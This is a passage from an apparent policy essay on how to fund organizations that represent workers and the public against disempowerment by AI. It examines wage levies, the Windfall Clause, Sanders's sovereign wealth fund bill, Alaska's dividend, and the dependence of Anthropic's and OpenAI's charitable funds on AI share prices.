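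A levy on wages has the same weakness as union dues, because it raises less when wages fall. A 0.5% levy on €120 billion of wages raises €600 million a year. If AI reduced those wages by a fifth, to €96 billion, the levy would raise €480 million, and the chamber would lose €120 million a year just as more people needed its help.

Austria would have to raise the rate from 0.5% to 0.625% (0.5 ÷ 0.8) to recover that from the remaining wages. Somebody earning €3,000 would pay €18.75 a month instead of €15. This seems affordable, but parliament would have to change the law, and the rate would have to keep rising if wages kept falling, reaching 1% when the wage bill had halved.

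The government could instead charge AI companies. The table below uses invented revenue figures to illustrate a levy on what Austrian customers pay for AI. It assumes that all of this AI replaces workers and that the levy has to cover only the €24 billion in lost wages.

| Cost of AI compared with the wages it replaces | AI companies' revenue in Austria | Rate that would raise €120 million |
|---|---|---|
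| The same | €24 billion | 0.5% |
| A quarter | €6 billion | 2% |
| A tenth | €2.4 billion | 5% |

The cheaper AI is, the higher the rate of a levy on AI revenue has to be, because more of the savings go to the businesses that use AI rather than the companies that sell it. The levy would not tax those savings. It would also have to apply to sales in Austria regardless of where the seller reports its income.

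Replacing the whole loss would also change the chamber's incentives. Take the middle row, and suppose a worker earning €40,000 a year loses their job to AI that costs €10,000. The chamber received €200 from the worker's wages and would receive the same from a 2% levy on the AI, so it would no longer have a financial reason to prefer the worker. A 1% levy would recover only half the loss but would leave the chamber some reason to defend jobs. A body representing people against AI-driven disempowerment might therefore do better with a lower AI levy and some savings than with a levy that replaces all its lost income.

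### Governments as buyers, investors and tax collectors

A government that sponsors opposition to AI companies may also be their customer. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic to supply their chatbots for a nominal $1. American unions want rules that reserve decisions for human officials, but agencies that come to rely on AI to save on staff have a reason to resist such rules.

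Some governments also own shares in chipmakers and AI developers. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In September 2025 Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, took part in a funding round for the AI developer Mistral. In February 2026 GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, and the Abu Dhabi state-backed investor MGX also took part.

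Small states with large investment funds have more money at stake in these investments, relative to their size, than the United States does. A reform that reduced Intel's value by 2% would cost the US government about $180 million, based on the price it paid for its shares, which is trivial in a federal budget of around $7 trillion. Its reason for buying the shares is probably a bigger obstacle to reform than the potential loss. It wants a strong domestic chip industry, so it would resist a rule that weakened Intel even if it owned no shares.

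Governments can also get revenue from AI chip sales. Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, and in December President Trump announced a 25% share for a more powerful Nvidia chip. These sums are small compared with income tax. If they grew enough to replace taxes on wages, the government would begin to resemble the rentier states discussed earlier.

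The conflict of interest is sharpest over military use. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026 it demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would both make a government less dependent on its citizens.

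Different parts of a government can have different interests. A labor ministry may want to protect jobs while the defense ministry buys drones, and a legislature can fund groups that the executive dislikes. But an annual grant usually leaves the recipient exposed to whoever controls the next budget. A compulsory levy controlled by elected representatives gives the recipient more protection from every part of government.

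### The White House accord and the Manchester Compact

Recent government initiatives on AI have mostly concerned what companies must do rather than who represents the public. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

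None of these commitments funds an organization that represents workers or the public, or gives one a seat. The auditors may well catch mistakes the companies would have missed. But the companies will hire them, and their job is to check whether a company follows its rules, not to argue that the rules should protect people's jobs or their influence over government.

Britain's proposal bears more directly on disempowerment. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office wrote in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on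 AI.

The announced plan does not fund or seat public representatives either. It focuses mainly on AI that improves itself without human direction. A country could keep humans in charge of AI while most of its citizens lost their say over those humans. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so legal rights to representation may not come soon.

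Still, the compact is only a proposal, and its terms could change. Past G20 presidencies have consulted the L20 and C20, which are international groupings of unions and civil society organizations, respectively. Britain could give them a formal part in the independent checks, but it would also need to pay for their staff and experts. Otherwise, the participants would mainly be organizations that can already afford them.

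## Dividend and windfall funds: proposals and Alaska's experience

Unions and Austria's Chamber of Labour are funded from wages, so they would lose income as AI took over work. A fund that held AI shares or collected AI profits would gain income instead, so it could afford to represent people when they most needed it. However, the best-known proposals for such funds would spend the money mostly on cash payments to individuals or on public services, and none appears to set money aside for organizations that represent the public.

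### The Windfall Clause

The EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the idea that AI developers should promise in advance to give away extreme profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a draft contract. A developer that signed would owe nothing in an ordinary year. If its annual profits became large relative to world economic output, it would owe a rising share of them to bodies that spend money for the common good.

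The rates work like income tax brackets. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate them with a developer that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they take world output to be $268 trillion:

| Part of the profit | Share of world output | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2.412 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Last $2.32 trillion | Above 1% | 20% | $464 billion |

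The total is $488.12 billion, or about 10% of the developer's profit. The rate would rise to 50% on any profit above 10% of world output, but no company is likely to earn that much.

The thresholds are so high that the clause could miss gradual disempowerment altogether. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company that earned $1 trillion would owe 1% of everything above $120 billion, or $8.8 billion. Ten such companies would together owe $88 billion. A single company that earned their combined $10 trillion would owe about $1.77 trillion, 20 times as much. The clause depends on one company earning far more than the others, but people could lose their jobs and influence just as easily to ten companies of similar size.

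### Enforcement and what became of the idea

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to calculate payments from a company's consolidated profits, so that it could not hide money in a subsidiary. They also wanted small payments to begin well before a windfall, partly because a company that had been paying for years would struggle to argue in court that it had never meant to be bound. The recipients would be parties to the contract. One variant would give a nonprofit bonds that convert into company shares once profits pass the threshold, which would leave less to dispute afterward.

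In an earlier paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) conceded that a company might still find loopholes or break its promise, and that the clause alone probably could not prevent a breach. A company that earned more than 1% of world output could afford years of litigation, and its government might depend on its taxes.

Companies can also change a promise before it costs them anything. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention as a similar model, but it dropped its profit caps when it restructured in October 2025.

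The clause was easiest to sign when a windfall seemed unlikely. In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that signing would have an expected cost of $649 million in today's terms for a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. At a 10% chance, the expected cost would be $6.5 billion. Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues thought the clause was lawful largely because its expected cost was low, so their argument weakens as AI profits grow.

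No leading developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The idea continues mainly through the Windfall Trust, a project that began with the question of who should hold the money. The Future of Life Institute describes a fund in which everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, payments would start with the poorest people and create a slowly rising minimum income. Yelizarova argues for such a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*.

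The trust now also works on government policy. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers governments a guide to possible responses to economic disruption from AI. This change of direction is sensible because a government can compel a company to pay. But a national government is much less likely to share the money with other countries, and O'Keefe and colleagues considered such sharing one of the clause's main advantages over a tax.

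### Who would own the shares and who would vote them

The 2023 paper *Democratising AI* treats sharing AI profits as one of several things people mean by making AI democratic. A public fund can share profits without giving the public any control, because the people who receive the money may not be the ones who vote the fund's shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, goes furthest on control. It would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half their stock as a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, the commission would use its votes to block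 decisions that harm Americans.

The same announcement promises more than $1,000 a year for each American, which is 5% of $7 trillion divided among about 340 million people. But the fund could not sell its shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the money would come from the companies' dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. If the companies paid out 1% of their value each year, each American would get about $200.

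According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But in a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund.

The American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, objects that one commission with votes in every leading AI company would lead rivals to coordinate. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, but the institute doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. The concern is reasonable, because an owner of every competitor has less reason to want low prices. But a common owner could also help opponents of disempowerment by asking every company to accept the same limit on automation, which none of them would want to accept alone.

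OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 1% to 5% stake in the company, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

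Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found that no legal mechanism existed for such a transfer. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of this each year could give each American $5. The government would also own part of a company it regulates, a conflict that Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. A small gift might be a cheap way for OpenAI to give officials and voters a reason to treat it leniently. Companies seem to dislike public control most. Sanders told NPR that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "was not enthusiastic" about his plan.

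Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxing companies to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. In 2025 he floated a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue that AI companies earn when people use their models. If that revenue were $100 billion a year, the tax would raise $3 billion. The tax would give the public no shares or votes in the companies, but it would also mean the government had no shareholding to protect.

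In October 2026, a day after Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, Elon Musk recommended giving shares "directly to the public" instead. He then said he would give one of his shares in SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, to every "kid" in America in 2027. Berkowitz (2026) valued the gift at a little over $10.5 billion, or $146 per child, in *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*. Musk did not say whether the promise covered noncitizens or give details of how he would carry it out, according to Chapman (2026) in *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company*.

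Even if every child's share carried a vote, 72 million votes would have little effect, because Musk owns billions of shares. Families would also face a free-rider problem, since owning one share gives them little reason to study a company's ballot, and many would probably sell.

| Proposal | Who would own the assets | Who would vote the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, paid in cash | Existing shareholders keep their shares | Existing shareholders |
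| Windfall Clause, paid in shares | A nonprofit | The nonprofit, if its shares carry votes |
| Windfall Trust | Everyone on Earth, through the trust | Undecided |
| Sanders's bill | A federal fund | Seven commissioners |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | A public fund | Undecided |
| Amodei's tax | Existing shareholders keep their shares | Existing shareholders |
| Musk's promise | Presumably the children | Unspecified |

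Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that public ownership should be judged mainly by whether it gives people a say in how a few companies remake work and public debate. By that standard, the US government's stake in Intel is a poor model. The stake is worth about five times what the government paid, but the government took it with little public debate and got little say in how Intel is run.

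### What Alaska's dividend organized

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a public fund since 1982, so its history is the best available evidence on whether regular payments lead the public to organize. The evidence is imperfect because there is no similar state without a dividend to compare Alaska with.

Oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling rights in 1969, and the state spent the money within a few years. Many Alaskans thought their politicians had wasted it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

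Governor Jay Hammond wanted to pay some of the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings to residents so that each would have a personal reason to protect the fund. His original plan gave more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck down this plan in June 1982, and the state paid every eligible resident $1,000 later that year.

Hammond's strategy worked for a long time. In 1999, after oil prices collapsed, the state held an advisory vote on whether to use some of the fund's earnings to balance its budget, after first paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83% of voters still said no. Politicians left the dividend formula alone for another 17 years.

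Then oil prices fell again, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050, so a family of four lost more than $4,000. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needed a yearly appropriation like any other spending. Supporters of the dividend formed groups such as Permanent Fund Defenders, which campaigned to write it into the state constitution. In 2018 Walker abandoned his campaign for reelection, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full dividend and repay the missing money.

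Supporters still have not restored the old formula. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, about a quarter of what the formula would have paid. The dividend seems to have created many motivated voters but only small organizations, as Olson would expect when campaigning takes far more time and money than voting.

Those voters have also shown limited interest in defending anything else. In 2019 Dunleavy tried to pay for a larger dividend partly by cutting the state university, health care and other services. The cuts provoked large protests and a campaign to recall him, so defenders of public services were often working against defenders of the dividend. In 2022 some dividend supporters backed a convention to rewrite the state constitution, but about 70% of voters rejected it.

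Decades of annual dividends from oil wealth also did not produce a majority of Alaskan voters for taking more from oil companies. In 2014 about 53% voted to keep a tax cut for the companies, and in 2020 about 58% rejected a tax increase. The dividend may have had little to do with these results, because the companies greatly outspent their opponents both times and many Alaskans worried about oil jobs.

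Since 2009, Alaskans have been able to donate part of their dividend to charities when they apply for it, through a program called Pick.Click.Give. In its best years the program raised about $3 million, or roughly a quarter of 1% of the dividends paid. Most of that went to charities such as food banks and animal shelters. An advocacy group that relied on voluntary gifts from dividends would probably get very little.

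### What 1% of a fund could pay for

Alaska's fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 residents, or over $100,000 each. An AI fund of similar size would be worth far less per person if all Americans shared it. If it held $75 billion and paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $3 billion, or about $9 for each of 340 million people. Few of them would join a campaign to defend a $9 payment. Paying everyone $1,000 a year at the same rate would require a fund of $8.5 trillion.

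The payments would do even less to replace lost wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. If AI eliminated 1% of that, they would lose $120 billion a year, 40 times what the fund paid out.

A small fund could do more by paying for organizations. One percent of its yearly payout is $30 million, which would cost each person nine cents and could give 100 groups $300,000 each every year. That is three times the size of Humanity AI's open call, but much less than 1% of American unions' estimated dues.

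A law that set aside the money before anyone received a dividend would also prevent free riding, but deciding who gets the $30 million is a harder problem.

### Trustees, juries and vouchers

O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that the public might elect some of the people who distribute a windfall. Members of Austria's Chamber of Labour already elect the assemblies that control a much larger budget. An AI fund could send everyone a ballot with their dividend claim form, much as Alaska now registers eligible dividend applicants to vote.

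But turnout in the chamber's elections is low, and people with nine cents at stake would have even less reason to vote. Companies would have much more at stake, and judging by what AI super PACs spent in 2026, the industry could easily afford to contest seats on a board that pays its critics. The fund would probably need strict limits on campaign spending, or trustees who serve a single long term.

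If decision-makers were chosen by lot (sortition), there would be no election to buy. In 2024 the heiress Marlene Engelhorn asked 50 randomly selected Austrian residents to give away €25 million of her fortune. After several weekends of discussion and advice from experts, they divided it among 77 organizations, including the Momentum Institut, a think tank that favors higher taxes on wealth. That choice is encouraging, but Engelhorn also favored such taxes, so the group was not defying its sponsor.

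People chosen by lot serve briefly and often know little about the subject, so the staff who pick their experts and prepare their options can have a lot of influence. A new group each year might also drop the previous group's grantees. An AI fund could reduce both problems by replacing a third of the members each year and making grants for five years at a time. Companies might still lobby the members but would have less time to build relationships with them.

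Vouchers would let everyone choose a group directly. Dividing the $30 million equally would give each person a nine-cent voucher, which is hardly worth the trouble. The fund could instead give $100 vouchers to 300,000 people picked by lot each year, or divide the whole sum according to how many people named each group.

Participation depends heavily on how easy it is to take part. Seattle gives residents $100 in vouchers to donate to candidates in city elections, but only about 3% of eligible residents used them in 2017, the first year, and about 7% in 2019. In Italy, taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a nonprofit by filling in a box on their tax return, at no cost to themselves. Each year more than 15 million people do so, and the program distributes about half a billion euros. A choice on the dividend form would be closer to the Italian system.

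Italian taxpayers favor well-known charities, and a cancer research foundation gets the most. A fund meant to support advocacy would therefore have to limit which groups people could choose, and whoever wrote the list would have considerable power. An objective rule would be safer than an official's judgment. For example, the list could include any group that had at least 5,000 members, took no money from AI companies and let its members elect its leaders.

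All three designs would also need legal permission to fund lobbying. US rules generally stop organizations from spending federal grants on lobbying. If the $30 million came from a federal fund, it might pay for little more than research and public education unless Congress made an exception.

### Would the fund defend AI profits?

The shared-interest argument applies to the public too. If people live on dividends from AI companies, they may oppose any reform that reduces AI profits, and the fund's managers may be reluctant to pay groups that propose one.

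A $75 billion fund would give the public only a tiny conflict of interest. If the fund held only AI shares and a reform reduced their value by 2%, the yearly payout would fall by $60 million, or about 18 cents per person. Advocacy groups would lose $600,000 of their $30 million. Someone whose job the reform protected would gain far more than the 18 cents they lost.

The conflict grows with the dividend. If AI had replaced most work and people lived on $30,000 a year from the fund, the same reform would cost each of them $600. A dividend large enough to organize people, as Alaska's dividend partly did, could also make them protective of the companies that pay for it. They might still support reforms that gave them more say, but only if they thought the added say was worth the lost income.

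The simplest remedy is to invest outside AI. Alaska turned much of its oil money into a worldwide portfolio, and OpenAI's proposal would also spread the fund's investments. A fund that sold its AI shares would have little reason to protect AI profits, but it would give up its shareholder votes. Sanders's bill would keep those votes by forbidding the fund to sell. Defenders can argue that public owners have different interests from private ones. A person who owns an equal share of the fund and also works for a living would often be better off with lower profits and more jobs. But seven commissioners nominated by the president might not vote the way that person would, especially if the government needed the revenue.

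Legislators could keep both the votes and an independent source of money for advocacy by separating the two when they set up the fund. One percent of $75 billion is $750 million. A separate endowment of that size, invested outside AI and paying out 4% a year, would provide the same $30 million, and its trustees would not depend on the main fund. Alaska's history suggests that a constitution would protect such an endowment better than an ordinary law. The state's constitution has kept politicians from spending the Permanent Fund's principal since 1976, but only a statute protected the dividend, and a governor halved it with a veto.

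## Financial filings: how far patrons' wealth depends on AI companies

A public endowment could avoid a conflict of interest by investing outside AI. But the largest new charitable fortunes in the United States consist almost entirely of shares in the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and recent filings show roughly how large those fortunes are. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to file an S-1, the disclosure document that US law requires before such a sale. The OpenAI Foundation has filed its first tax return since OpenAI's restructuring. Asset and payout figures test the shared-interest argument more rigorously than donors' accounts of their own motives.

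### Anthropic's fund, match and pledges

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic and starts with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64.

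Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity so that the fund could give in more ways, including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers whose jobs AI makes unstable. An LLC also avoids the limits on charities' lobbying, but Anthropic promises that none of the fund's Anthropic shares will go toward lobbying or political giving in any country. The promise still seems to let the fund support a group that recruits members, bargains with employers or takes them to court.

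In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not announced the fund's overseers, recipients or payment schedule. The company has promised more detail in the coming months. For now, the fund is better thought of as part of an AI developer than as an independent windfall fund.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a program for donating their shares. The company gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with about $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, so about two thirds of the pledged shares must come from longer-serving staff.

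The seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal shares, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the initial price of $83. But the pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic's S-1 calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. If 80% of their shares is worth $112 billion, cofounders who kept their pledges in full would still hold $28 billion in shares, an average of $4 billion each.

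### What a dollar of share price is worth to charity

TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth $156 billion in total at about $95 a share. Canelakes repeated the calculation at two lower prices. The table breaks down each total, assuming the number of shares stays the same.

| | At about $95 | At $87.64 | At $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | $74 billion | $70 billion |
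| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | $21 billion | $20 billion |
| Company match | $53 billion | $49 billion | $46 billion |
| Total | $156 billion | $144 billion | $136 billion |

Each dollar of the share price is worth about $1.6 billion to charity, or $3 billion if the cofounders keep their pledges. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. That fall reduced the amount for charity by about $39 billion, not counting the pledges.

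The rule for adding shares makes the Public Benefit Fund's value even more sensitive to the share price than an ordinary shareholder's stake. The baseline is reportedly $83 a share, so the board could first add shares at about $124.50. If the company's total number of shares hasn't changed by then, 2% of the company will be about 339 million shares, worth $42 billion. Adding them would bring the fund to about $148 billion, double its value before the 42% rise in the share price.

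Suppose the price was about to reach $125, and a reform that cut Anthropic's value by 2% held it at $122.50. The fund would lose $2.1 billion on the shares it already had. It would also miss the extra $42 billion, at least until the price recovered. The fund might not get that money even at $125, because the board could decline to add the shares. But anyone who wanted the fund to grow would have good reason to dislike a reform at that moment.

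Most of these donors cannot yet remove the conflict of interest by selling their shares, because most shareholders face a lockup of up to 180 days and the cofounders face one of up to a year.

### The OpenAI Foundation's assets and grants

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes The New York Times' account of the foundation's tax return, which values its OpenAI equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. The foundation is now the largest American charity by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

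In 2025 the foundation granted about $41 million, or 0.025% of its year-end assets, to more than 200 organizations. Almost all of the money apparently went through the first round of its People-First AI Fund. The percentage understates the foundation's generosity, because OpenAI completed the restructuring only in late October and the foundation can't easily spend shares in a private company.

Its plans for 2026 were much larger. In March, OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and economic impact, community programs and "AI resilience" (preparing society for the problems AI creates). Part of this counts toward an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according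 to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). One billion dollars is about 0.6% of what the foundation held at the end of 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation's first large grants went to medical research. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes $100 million for life sciences in April, followed by a new program on jobs and economic futures. The foundation has since also listed "AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy" among its areas. Grants to organizations that represent workers would fit best in the jobs program, but that program could just as easily fund forecasts and retraining.

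### A charity that controls its own source of income

The foundation also controls OpenAI. When Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring, it secured a commitment that the foundation alone would appoint the company's directors, according to Delaware News (2025). The foundation also keeps control under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It can remove directors too, and its own directors sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*.

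Unlike any other patron, the foundation could therefore limit what a leading AI company does without funding any advocates. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), from a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the two states won. The coalition considers the most important to be that, when OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must think only of the company's mission of making sure advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

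That duty might not cover gradual disempowerment, though. The directors could probably still consider profits when deciding whether to release an otherwise harmless product that did the work of a million clerks.

Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, regards the financial tie as an advantage. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes him saying that the more OpenAI succeeds, "the more the nonprofit's equity stake will be worth". He is right, and this may be all that matters for a charity that funds medical research. But the tie also gives the charity a financial interest in OpenAI's success, which could discourage it from funding opposition to automation.

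A reform that cut OpenAI's value by 2% would cost the foundation about $3.3 billion, 80 times what it granted in 2025. Under the earlier model of a patron's decision, the foundation would support a $10 million campaign for the reform only if it valued the reform at more than $4.3 billion. For a patron with no AI wealth, the threshold would be $1 billion.

Some observers compare the foundation to Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs and spends its share of the profits on science and health. The comparison is reasonable for medical grants. It fits less well for protecting people from disempowerment by AI, because an AI company's growth could weaken the people its foundation is trying to help, which higher insulin sales don't usually do.

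### How much the donors might give each year

Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records a July debate between Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist. Berger put the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors at perhaps $400 billion. The later figures add up to a similar total of $415 billion, with $167 billion from the foundation, $136 billion from Anthropic's fund, employees and match at the initial share price, and $112 billion from the cofounders.

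The two disagreed more about how quickly donors would spend it. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, assumed in a widely read essay that they would spend 10% a year. Berger called this "not a crazy assumption", though a very uncertain one. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that it would mean roughly $40 billion a year, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Reich replied that even in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year.

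The table applies several rates to $400 billion and compares the results with the $100 million a year that Humanity AI's ten foundations have promised.

| Share spent each year | Amount | Compared with Humanity AI | Share of the giving that would match Humanity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 billion | 40 times | 2.5% |
| 1.5% | $6 billion | 60 times | 1.7% |
| 5% | $20 billion | 200 times | 0.5% |
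| 10% | $40 billion | 400 times | 0.25% |

The lowest rate is probably too low for most of this money. Reich's figure is the share of their total wealth that rich people give, whereas much of the $400 billion already belongs to a charity or is promised to one. Private foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets a year. His figure may fit the cofounders' revocable pledges better.

Reich's other worry was donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. The donor gets the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, with no deadline. Berger thought such accounts paid out about 20% a year on average. Reich accepted an average of 15% to 20%, but pointed out that many account holders could still be giving almost nothing. He also said $40 billion might be too low, because people who expect AI to end scarcity within ten or twenty years should want to spend their money before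 then.

Even at the lowest estimate, AI-linked donors would give far more than older foundations' AI programs do. One percent of their giving would be $40 million if they gave $4 billion a year, and $400 million if they gave $40 billion. Whether they would put even 1% into organized representation depends partly on how they choose causes.

Berger thinks philanthropy is best suited to helping people whom both markets and elections overlook. For example, Coefficient has been the largest funder of campaigns to build more housing in American cities, because many of the people who would benefit don't live there yet and so can't vote there. This is very close to sponsoring a diffuse interest. But when Smith asked about American democracy, Berger said Coefficient didn't spend more on it because it was less neglected than other problems.

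A donor with the same outlook might pass over people who are losing influence to AI, since they are a majority and can vote. That would be a mistake if Olson was right, because a majority can be as unorganized as a minority. But Coefficient will not decide alone whether these people get funding. Berger expects existing organizations like his to guide well under half of the new money, and the OpenAI Foundation will decide how to use its own share.

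Reich has also found that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff. He thinks they can usually achieve only two of these goals, unless they give the money to an organization like Coefficient. Their dislike of permanent institutions is a problem for a cause that may need decades of representation. But a donor who wanted to spend quickly could endow a membership organization in a day.

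### Older endowments and pension funds

Foundations and pension funds with no special interest in AI also own AI shares, often through index funds. In mid-2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made up about a quarter of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A foundation that kept 40% of its endowment in a fund tracking that index had about 10% in those five companies. For an endowment the size of the Ford Foundation's $16 billion, that would be $1.6 billion.

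The Gates Foundation had a more direct link, because much of its money came from Microsoft. Between July and September 2025, the trust that invests its endowment sold nearly two thirds of its Microsoft shares. It kept about 9 million, worth roughly $4.8 billion, or about 6% of the endowment. A foundation can evidently quickly reduce its dependence on a company if it doesn't need the shares to control that company.

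CalPERS, which pays pensions to California's public employees, many of them union members, had about $556 billion in June 2025 and aimed to keep 37% of it in listed shares. The five companies made up about 15% of the world's stock market by value. If CalPERS held shares in the same proportions as that market, it had about $31 billion in the five, or 5.5% of its assets.

| Fund | AI-linked holding | Share of its assets | Loss if the holding falls by 2% |
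|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion | Nearly all | $3.3 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | All | $1.5 billion |
| CalPERS | $31 billion | 5.5% | $620 million |
| Gates Foundation's trust | $4.8 billion | About 6% | $96 million |

If AI companies lost 2% of their value, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about 2% of its assets, while CalPERS and the Gates Foundation would each lose only about 0.1%. The comparison is rough because Amazon and Meta still earn most of their money from shopping and advertising, and because CalPERS and the Gates Foundation also own shares in smaller AI companies. But these factors can't explain a nearly twentyfold difference.

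A pension fund's losses also affect its members only indirectly. CalPERS calculates most pensions from salary and years of service, so a retired clerk gets the same check even when Nvidia's shares fall. Public employers, and ultimately taxpayers, make up most of the shortfall.

US pension funds generally have to use their money for their members' benefits, so they couldn't sponsor much advocacy, but they can vote their shares. In 2024 the AFL-CIO Equity Index Fund, which invests union pension money in S&P 500 companies, filed a shareholder proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI. Apple's management opposed the proposal, and it failed with 37.5% of the vote. The fund could file it only because it owned Apple shares. For an investor with a small stake in every company, the pressure that AI shares let it put on the companies may outweigh the conflict of interest they create.

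These figures only partly support the premise that patrons' money is becoming tied to AI. Older institutions' wealth remains mostly independent of AI companies. The premise is true mainly because the new fortunes are so large that their owners could outspend the old foundations' AI programs many times over, even if the old foundations lost nothing.

### How legal form steers the money

Much of this money will probably never reach a group that campaigns or lobbies, even if its donors don't object to such groups, because American tax law gives them a strong reason to choose charities.

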